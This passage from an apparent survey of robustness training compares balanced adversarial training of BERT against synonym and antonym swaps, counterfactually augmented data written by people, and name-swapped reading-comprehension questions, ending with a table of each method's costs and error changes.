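| MRPC, BERT | 68% | 45% | 8% | 3% | 7% |
| SNLI, BERT | 70% | 44% | 27% | 4% | 15% |

Balanced training beat ordinary training on both attacks in all six comparisons, and accuracy on unaltered text stayed within 1 point. However, SAFER, the synonym-based method, resists synonym attacks much better than balanced training does. Balanced training also takes little compute, because it runs for two or three epochs and doesn't require a search for swaps that fool the model.

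The gains may be smaller on other kinds of edit, because training and testing used the same sources of synonyms and antonyms. Some of the gain on antonyms may also be spurious. The method pushes the antonym version away from the original even when the swap leaves the true label unchanged. A model that changes its answer in such a case makes a sensitivity error, but the test counts it as a success.

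Moving two representations apart also doesn't guarantee that the classifier will label the two inputs differently. The last layer may be insensitive to the direction in which they moved, and the contrastive loss doesn't train the classifier to output the new label.

### Edits that people write

People can supply both the edit and its correct new label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton call their minimally edited documents *counterfactually augmented data*.

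The benefit is easiest to see with two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Suppose each review appears in training twice, once in its original form and once with a small edit that reverses its label. Words that the edits leave unchanged occur equally often under both labels, so only the edited words can predict the label by themselves. If most reviews of horror films in the original data are negative, the word "horror" predicts a negative label there, but it no longer does in the paired data.

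The main cost is labour. Gardner and colleagues reported one to three minutes per edit. At that rate, 10,000 edits would take roughly 170 to 500 hours and cost $2,000 to $6,000 at $12 an hour. Their editors were experts, so real costs could be higher. The edits can also create new shortcuts. If editors usually reverse a review by adding "not", a model can learn to rely on that word, so it is worth testing the model on edits by people who didn't write the training data.

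In reading comprehension, automatic edits take less work. Welbl and colleagues' name-swapped questions can be added to the training data with the label "no answer", which SQuAD2.0 already provides. But the old answer is still correct for some altered questions, and others may have a different answer in the text. A model trained on too many wrong "no answer" labels could refuse questions that it should answer, which would lower its score on ordinary answerable questions.

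### Comparing the costs and gains

The table compares each method with similar robustness training that omits the method's main addition. No paper introducing a method in 2025 or 2026 seems to report both kinds of error in a comparable way.

| Method | Labels needed | Change in invariance errors | Change in sensitivity errors | Largest dataset tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Augmentation with adversarial training | None, but someone must choose harmless transformations | Fewer, but still more than an undefended network at large radii | Robustness harder to achieve as the radius grows | MNIST |
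| Altered digits, simultaneous training | 500 images labelled by ten people | Agreement with people up from 57.9% to 71.0% | Robust accuracy down from 88.9% to 79.0% | MNIST |
| Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training | None | Not measured | Robust accuracy at 8/255 up by about 1 point (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | SVHN by number of pictures, a ten-class part of ImageNet by picture size |
| Helper-based Adversarial Training | None, but needs a normally trained network | Unknown | Robust accuracy about the same | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in the outside comparison |
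| Balanced Adversarial Training | None, but needs lists of synonyms and antonyms | Antonym attack success down from 63% to 34% (BERT, MNLI) | Synonym attack success up from 11% to 26% (BERT, MNLI) | SNLI |
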